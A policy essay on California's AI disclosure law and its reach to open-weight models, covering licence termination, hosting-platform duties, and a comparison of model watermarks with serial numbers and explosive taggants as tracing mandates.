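| Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users add disclosures to what they record | 1 January 2028 |

California's duty to mark covers images, video and audio but not text. Text watermarks, which researchers have tested most thoroughly, are therefore irrelevant to compliance. The Act depends on marks for images and sound, and there is much less evidence about how well these survive changes to an open model.

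California requires an identification mark, a latent disclosure that names the provider and the system's version, gives the date and time, and includes a unique identifier. Europe's Code only encourages providers to record most of this. The identifier resembles a serial number, but California's Act does not require anyone to record which user received which number. The verification tool must not reveal personal information unless the person it concerns has agreed. A successful trace would therefore lead only to the system's provider.

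Under SB 1000, anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider. That apparently includes a student who fine-tunes an image model on watercolours and posts it online. A California State Assembly committee analysis listed the expansion to all generative AI systems among the bill's "various minor adjustments", though it was minor only for large companies. The legislature made compliance easier by allowing small providers to direct users to someone else's verification tool, but that tool has to be accessible through the system's user interface, and a file of weights has no interface. A link on the download page might be enough, but the Act does not settle this.

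The penalties do not depend on the provider's size. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in violation counts separately. After two weeks the student could owe $70,000, slightly more than the European maximum for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million. Officials may have little interest in suing students, but a lawyer advising a hobbyist will mention the statutory penalty.

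### What is technically feasible?

How far the Act reaches open models depends on a technical feasibility clause that SB 1000 moved. The earlier law required a disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, so the clause qualified only how durable the mark had to be. In SB 1000 it qualifies the whole duty. To the extent technically feasible, providers must include a latent disclosure that meets all the criteria, including that it be very difficult to remove.

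This wording can be read in two ways. A developer might argue that users of an open-weight model can delete the step that adds a disclosure, so no disclosure can be extraordinarily difficult to remove. Since none can meet all the criteria, the developer would owe none. The state might answer that "to the extent" means doing as much as possible, and that because adding metadata is easy, the developer must at least publish its model with software that adds it by default, even though a user can switch it off.

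The state's reading seems more natural, since a duty that applies "to the extent" feasible usually still covers whatever is possible. It would also do some good, because many users never change the default settings, and it would put little burden on developers. Under the developer's reading, the legislature would have deleted the user threshold to bring in small developers and then excused many of them in the same bill. Courts may have to decide, and until they do, a careful developer will include the metadata.

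### The dispute over open-source licences

The original Act required a provider to revoke a licence within 72 hours of learning that the licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add disclosures. Because the Act covered only systems with over a million users, this rule affected few open-weight developers. Early versions of SB 1000 kept the rule but removed the user threshold, which would have extended it to everyone who publishes a model.

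GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, objected together with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models. They argued that compulsory termination is incompatible with open-source licensing. Apache 2.0, a common open licence, grants its permissions irrevocably, so a developer that has used it generally cannot withdraw them from one person. People who received a copy from that person also hold their own permission from the original developer. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, also objected.

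In July 2026 Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how the licences work. He also thought the dispute was irrelevant, because the AI systems concerned were not free and open-source software. He has a good case that they weren't, since most open-weight developers hold back their training data. But the practical problem remains whatever people call the models, because a developer that has released weights under an irrevocable licence can't revoke it.

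Legislators had already softened the bill in June by limiting the termination rule to licensees whom the provider can identify and adding that providers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. The version before the Assembly in August still required termination. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the enacted law instead gives a provider 72 hours after discovering the change to either terminate the licence or notify the licensee of the breach. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the disclosures or stop using and sharing the system, and must report which it did. If it does neither, or sends no report, the provider must tell the attorney general.

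Suppose the student learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a named company has stripped the disclosures from her watercolour model. She has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send a notice. If she sends it at the last moment, the company has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to respond. She does not have to revoke anything. If an anonymous user had stripped the disclosures, or if she had never heard about it, she would have no duty to act.

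Lawmakers therefore accepted the main objection in the final text. A developer can comply without breaking the promise in its licence, because the order to stop using the system now comes from the state. This conflicts less with open-source licensing than compulsory revocation would, because open-source software has always been subject to laws on what people may do with it. When granting a licence, developers must still tell licensees about their duties, which an open-source developer could presumably do with a notice beside the download.

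The legislature did not restore the user threshold, and it kept the principle that a person who modifies an open model must preserve its disclosures or stop sharing it. This limits what people can lawfully do with the model in California, even if the licence permits more. In practice the rule will mostly affect identifiable companies, since a provider cannot report someone it cannot identify.

### Hosting platforms from January 2027

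From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download the source code or weights of generative AI systems must not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures in its output. AB 853 created this duty, and SB 1000 kept it and greatly increased the number of systems it covers. The duty applies to hosting platforms of any size. It clearly covers Hugging Face and GitHub, and seems to cover a university that keeps copies of models on its own server.

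The duty does not fit bare weights well, because the program that runs the model adds the metadata. Europe separates models from systems and places the duty on systems. California's definition of a hosting platform instead treats weights as belonging to a system, so a host might have to decide whether a model on its site "places disclosures" without knowing which program people will use to run it. Under the feasibility clause, a model complies without a disclosure if its developer cannot feasibly include one, and a host may offer that model.

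The Act's effect on hosts will also depend heavily on the word "knowingly". A host that tests every image model will learn which ones lack disclosures and must then remove them. The Act does not require testing, and a host that does none may know too little to have to act, so hosts have some reason not to test. A complaint that identifies a particular model would presumably make the host aware of the problem, and hosts may come to treat such complaints much as they treat reports of copyright infringement.

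Hosts could ask uploaders to declare that their software adds disclosures. This would be easy, but hosts would be relying on the uploader's word, as Hugging Face already does for its records of base models. Hosts could also block people in California from downloading some models. Neither step would affect copies that people have already downloaded, and people outside California could still download the blocked models and pass them on.

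The penalty for a host is unclear. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), describing the law in August, listed AI providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices as liable. SB 1000 extended the $5,000 penalty to any violator, which now appears to include hosts, but each day counts as a separate violation only for those three groups. A site that knowingly offered 100 non-compliant models might owe $500,000 if each model is a violation, or $5,000 if a court treated them all as one. A large platform could easily afford the smaller sum, but the larger one would give it a strong reason to remove any model that attracts a complaint.

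## Does the precedent support a mandate for open-weight models?

Supporters and opponents of a law requiring developers to mark the weights of open models can both appeal to the history of guns and explosives.

### The two arguments

The argument for a mandate has four steps:

1. Governments, makers and most users accept marks on dangerous goods that have lawful uses.
2. The marks help investigators trace misuse.
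3. Open-weight models resemble those goods in the respects that matter.
4. Governments should therefore require developers to mark open-weight models.

The argument against draws on the same history:

1. Marking mandates have held only where makers were few, removing the mark was hard and the unmarked supply was small.
2. Open-weight models meet none of these conditions.
3. A mandate would therefore burden only the people who comply.

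Neither side's premises are enough to support its conclusion. Supporters also have to show that the benefits of tracing would outweigh its burdens. Opponents have to show that nearly everyone who misuses a model would remove the mark, even though most people who misuse guns seem to leave the serial number intact.

The table compares the conditions in the opponents' argument, and two others, with what happened to each mandate.

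| Mark | Makers | Removing it | Unmarked supply | Custody record | Organised opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agents in plastic explosives | Few | Hard | Old stocks, home-made explosives | Not needed | Little | In force since 1998 |
| Taggants in Swiss explosives | Three for high explosives | Hard | Gunpowder, home-made mixtures | Often stops at the maker | Very little | Compulsory since 1980 |
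| Taggants in American explosives | Several large firms | Hard, but bombers could switch materials | Potentially large | Missing for most gunpowder | Strong | Research stopped in 1980 |
| Printed codes on European explosives | Licensed factories | Easy, and a blast destroys them | Home-made and some bulk explosives | Reaches the last user | Little | In force since 2013 |
| Serial numbers on American guns | Many, all licensed | Easy with a file | Old guns, later ghost guns | Stops at the last sale by a dealer | Strong against registers | Routine since 1968 |
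| Codes on American bullets | Factories and people who load their own | Evasion easier than removal | Billions of older rounds | None for most ammunition | Strong | No mandate passed |
| Microstamps on California pistols | Established gunmakers | Easy with a file or a new firing pin | All existing pistols | Stops at the last sale by a dealer | Strong | No marked pistol sold under the law |
| Watermarks in open-weight models | Few major developers, very many modifiers | Easy, and fine-tuning weakens them | Every model already released | Uploaders' own statements | Hosts and open-source groups fought a related rule | No clear legal duty |

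### Testing the premises

Governments and makers do accept some marks, as supporters say, but their acceptance of one kind is poor evidence that they would accept another. American explosives makers have put a code on every cartridge of high explosive since about 1970, yet the same industry fought to keep taggants out of the explosive itself. A signed model file resembles the printed code, while a watermark trained into the weights is more like the taggant, because it is inside the product and has to survive whatever users do to it.

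The evidence that marks help trace misuse is strong only for guns, and there it shows only that most traces produce a buyer's name. Taggants contributed to one American conviction, and there is no public record of a bomb being detected because of a marker in plastic explosives.

The opponents' historical claim is wrong about guns. The 1968 serial number mandate has lasted 58 years, even though anyone with a file can remove the number, thousands of businesses hold licences, and Americans already owned a great many guns when Congress acted. Europe's mandate to label explosives has also held, although a thief can peel off the label. Having few makers doesn't guarantee success either, since the established gunmakers kept selling older pistols in California.

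The outcomes correlate more closely with organised opposition than with the number of makers. Mandates stalled in the three American cases where makers and gun owners fought the mark itself, and succeeded where hardly anyone opposed it. But people fight harder against proposals that burden them more, so opposition may partly reflect how badly the mark suits the product. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of opposition from the effect of a poorly suited mark.

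Opponents can repair their argument by replacing their three conditions with two. In the mandates that lasted, makers could not lawfully sell the goods without the mark, and the mark stayed readable in ordinary use for as long as it was needed. An owner can fire a pistol for thirty years without damaging its serial number. A European quarry destroys the label when it uses the explosive, but nobody needs to trace that explosive afterward.

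Open weights do badly on the second condition because fine-tuning, which is an ordinary use, weakens every published watermark. Whether they meet the first condition depends on whether a developer can reach its users without going through a company that the law can regulate.

### Differences that cut both ways

A serial number on a pistol is useful because the pistol is in one place at a time and a dealer has to hand it over, which creates a custody record. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for free and keep the original, and copying creates no record. Developers' declarations of a model's ancestry are also unreliable. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of how people publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, found that people who try to trace a model's ancestry run into fragmented registries and undocumented base models. Counts of derivatives differ widely. Alibaba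 told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000, while a Hugging Face analysis published the same month counted 151,448.

Other differences favour marking. A watermark can make a model write worse, but a developer can measure the loss of quality before release, and a watermark can't react with an explosive as a taggant can. Watermarking also costs very little per copy. Preparing one watermark for merging took 48 hours of training. If a high-end chip rents for $3 an hour (an invented price), that training would cost $144, or about 0.014 cents per copy over a million downloads. Taggants would have cost about 16 cents a pound.

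The evidence is also easier to recover. Investigators had to sift bomb debris for plastic chips, but a fake photograph arrives intact, often on the victim's own phone. Investigators still need the key to read a hidden watermark, and someone may have damaged the watermark by re-saving the image or rewording the text.

Developers have not adopted marks despite these low costs. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families, or in those of several image and video models often used for deepfakes. A developer may mark a model without reporting it, but outsiders can't use a mark they don't know about. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption*, blame the lack of adoption on competitive risk, disputes over who controls the detector,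 and problems of attribution. The competitive risk is that a company that marks its text may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Liu and colleagues think marks that identify the model itself suit developers better, presumably because they help a developer prove that someone copied its work. Some people who make harmful models also want to catch copying. In *Monet*, a study of image models made for harmful purposes, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found that four developers had put a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. The phrases let them find stolen copies with a search engine, and may get the copies deleted from strictly moderated sites. European explosives makers similarly accepted codes partly because these helped them count their own stock.

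Some people reject the comparison with dangerous goods because a stick of dynamite is dangerous whatever its owner intends, while most open models are not. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own August report, models with under a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads. The report's example of a heavily used model, downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, turns sentences into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. It generates no text or images to watermark.

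That objection defeats a mandate for every open-weight model, but not one limited to models that can generate realistic images or fluent text. The definition of a covered model would therefore matter as much as the definition of "frame or receiver" did in gun law. Supporters of open AI raise a different objection. *Open-source AI backers share security concerns, urge provenance review* (Baksh, 2025) reports that they want policymakers to track the origin of all AI models instead of writing separate rules for open ones. Such a rule would be fairer, but it would not produce equal results, because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can mark every output and a developer of open weights can't.

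### Few big developers, few big hosts

The number of models on Hugging Face, 2.96 million by August 2026, does not make a mandate hopeless, because most of them have almost no users. According to The AI Wire's summary, 1.5 percent of them, or about 44,000, account for 99.2 percent of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used a stricter count, ignoring repeat downloads by the same user on the same day, and found that 2,875 models made up 49.6 percent of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

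There are also few leading developers. Alibaba says people downloaded its open models more than three billion times in six months, and Hugging Face's figures for 2026 show 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to Fortune. A duty on a few dozen companies would therefore cover the developers of a large share of the models people use, though Alibaba, which has the most downloads, is Chinese.

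But many users never download the original. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, mostly through people who adapt and repackage other developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Such conversions are usually quantized copies, which tend to keep a watermark, but fine-tuned versions are more likely to lose it.

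Hosting also looks concentrated, but the available figures mostly show how downloads divide among models on Hugging Face, not among hosts. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open language models, warns that much traffic may pass through other sites, such as ModelScope in China, and that a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers. Exact shares therefore cannot be established.

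Harmful image models are concentrated on different sites. Wang and colleagues searched eight hosts for image models that advertised a purpose the hosts' own rules prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by May 2026. Civitai and CivArchive listed 79 percent of them, and Hugging Face listed under 3 percent. Wang and colleagues counted each version and copy separately, and included models that imitate copyrighted characters or make legal pornography. An AI classifier sorted the models by their descriptions, and a hand check of 500 models found that about 88 percent of its labels were correct.

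Of these models, 22,135 named a base model, and 79 percent of those came from three families. If those three families had carried a mark that survived alteration, investigators could have linked most of the harmful models to their origin. But one of the three, the early versions of Stable Diffusion, accounts for 22 percent. People have had copies of it since 2022, and a law passed now could not mark those copies.

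### An altered model, reposted abroad

Suppose a French company publishes a marked image model. A stranger fine-tunes it to make sexual pictures of real women, strips out the software that adds metadata, and uploads the result anonymously to a site in a country with no marking rule. A man in California downloads it and makes pictures of a colleague. A mandate could put duties on hosts, require marks in outputs by default, or impose duties only after independent tests show the marks work.

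#### Duties on hosts

Something close to this happened in 2025. On 23 April Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day a large batch of harmful models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, a model index that publishes no content rules. In May, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them.

Volunteers had already begun copying the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies names like "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity found nothing, and built a separate website for locating them. The reporter found more than 5,000 copies by entering model names, hashes and other details that two University of Zurich researchers had saved before the deletions.

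A host could do the same automatically. If hosts shared the hashes of banned files, each could block exact copies with almost no effort and practically no false alarms. The list would not have caught the altered model in the example, because the alteration would have changed its hash.

Hosts hold the weights, so they could look for a fingerprint instead. Casper and colleagues say that nobody can yet do this across a whole platform, because mapping a site like Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons and existing methods work poorly on merged models. It would be easier to compare each new model with 100 popular base models. Hugging Face grew from 2.67 million models on 28 February 2026, the date of the crawl in *Learning From the Best*, to 2.96 million in August, or by nearly 2,000 a day. At that rate, the host would run about 200,000 comparisons a day, and that number would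 grow with uploads rather than with the square of the site's size.

A match would show that two models are related, but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that examines the weights of related models and infers which one behaves like the parent. The paper reports that the test withstands small random changes to the weights and the removal of some of them. The test would help a host decide whether an upload is a modified copy or an original that someone else copied.

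A fingerprint that compares two full sets of weights is also of little use for most harmful image models. About 95 percent of those in Wang and colleagues' collection are LoRAs, small add-on files that contain only the changes to a base model. Hosts would need a different test, or would have to rely on the uploader to name the base model.

The foreign site would have no duty. Of the harmful models, 41 percent were copies mirrored from another host, and about 12 percent remained available through CivArchive after their original host had banned them. Civitai's stricter rules hardly affected its own supply of new harmful models, which fell from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May.

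But sites without rules sometimes depend on companies that have them. CivArchive's upload guide recommends Hugging Face for storage, and about a quarter of the harmful models it lists had a copy there. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to 424 accounts. Even if regulators never found CivArchive's owners, they could require Hugging Face to remove the files, which would break many of the links. The archivists would probably move the files elsewhere, which would take time and money. Payment companies had already shown on Civitai that pressure through a supplier can work where a host's own rules had not.

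Hosts also have to act on what they know. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes sending Hugging Face the addresses of models that broke its rules. The company removed some of them, left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. Under California's rule, a similar report would matter only if it concerned missing disclosures, so a model that makes abusive pictures would comply if it labeled them correctly.

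Keyword searches can't replace such reports. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with terms that makers of abusive images often use, but these included "girl" and "realistic", which also appear with many harmless models.

#### Default marks in outputs

A law could instead require image programs to mark their output unless the user switches the mark off, but the stranger in the example would do so. Stable Diffusion's code came with a watermark in 2022, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that anyone could remove it by disabling a single line.

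However, if the program adds the mark by default, the man in California would still get marked pictures when he loaded the stranger's file into it and left its settings alone. To avoid the mark, he would have to choose another program or change the setting, and people who download a ready-made model may be less willing or able to do that than those who build one.

Some of these programs and services have identifiable owners. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub that used harmful image models, and two companies that ran 3,930 such models on their own servers for paying or registered developers to call. Those companies control every picture their servers produce, so a duty on them would work as well as it does for any closed system, wherever the model came from.

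A watermark in the French company's weights might survive the stranger's changes, but most existing tests cover text, and in those tests fine-tuning weakened the watermark. If it did survive, it would lead the police to the French company, which had done nothing wrong. The police would still have to find the man through his phone, his accounts or the colleague's suspicions.

The colleague may care less about which model made the pictures than about proving that they are fake. A detection mark would do that without a custody record or a list of users. This is a better reason for default marks than tracing is, but it justifies only detection marks, the simpler kind. However, if most lawful programs add marks, people may take an unmarked picture for a real one, which could make the stranger's unmarked fakes more convincing.

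#### Duties that wait for a test

The remaining design requires marking only after independent testers find that a mark meets a published standard. California's second microstamping law works roughly this way. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) criticises rules that skip this step, arguing that most watermarks are brittle, proprietary and hard to audit, so companies can claim compliance without achieving much. It proposes technical standards, audits and enforcement.

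Whether the duty to mark weights starts would depend mostly on what the test measures. Suppose the standard required a detector to find 90 percent of a model's outputs, with at most 1 percent false alarms, after common kinds of fine-tuning by users. OpenStamp, with 70 percent detection on answers to instructions, and OpenMark, with 17 percent after long training on mathematics, would both fail. There are no comparable results for image models, so the duty would not start.

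A weaker test would produce a mandate sooner but repeat the flaw in California's firing-pin test, which ignored reading errors. In the example, the weaker test would make the French company pay for a mark that the stranger's fine-tuning then erased. Waiting for a harder test would spare the company that expense but would not help the colleague.

Waiting also adds to the supply of unmarked models, which never wear out and which anyone can copy. Gun laws face this problem to a lesser degree. The problem is small while the available marks fade anyway, but it would grow sharply once a durable mark existed, because each month of delay in testing that mark would put more unmarked models into permanent circulation. The law would therefore have to name a tester, pay for the work and specify what happens if the tester misses its deadline.

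Some duties need not wait, because signatures and hashes already work and declaring a model's parents requires only writing them down. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard form on which developers would list the models, synthetic data and AI feedback that shaped a release. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar list for buyers, with technical checks proportionate to the risk. They add that the evidence a rule needs depends on its aim, so a rule about inherited security flaws should use evidence from the weights, while one about legal responsibility should use evidence about the publisher.

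The stranger would file no declaration, or a false one. Of the Hugging Face repositories that stored CivArchive's files, 80 percent had no description or an empty one. But a missing declaration is informative if most lawful developers file one. A host could keep undeclared models out of its search results, and a hospital could refuse to install them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that people can get around provenance tools but that the tools are still often informative.
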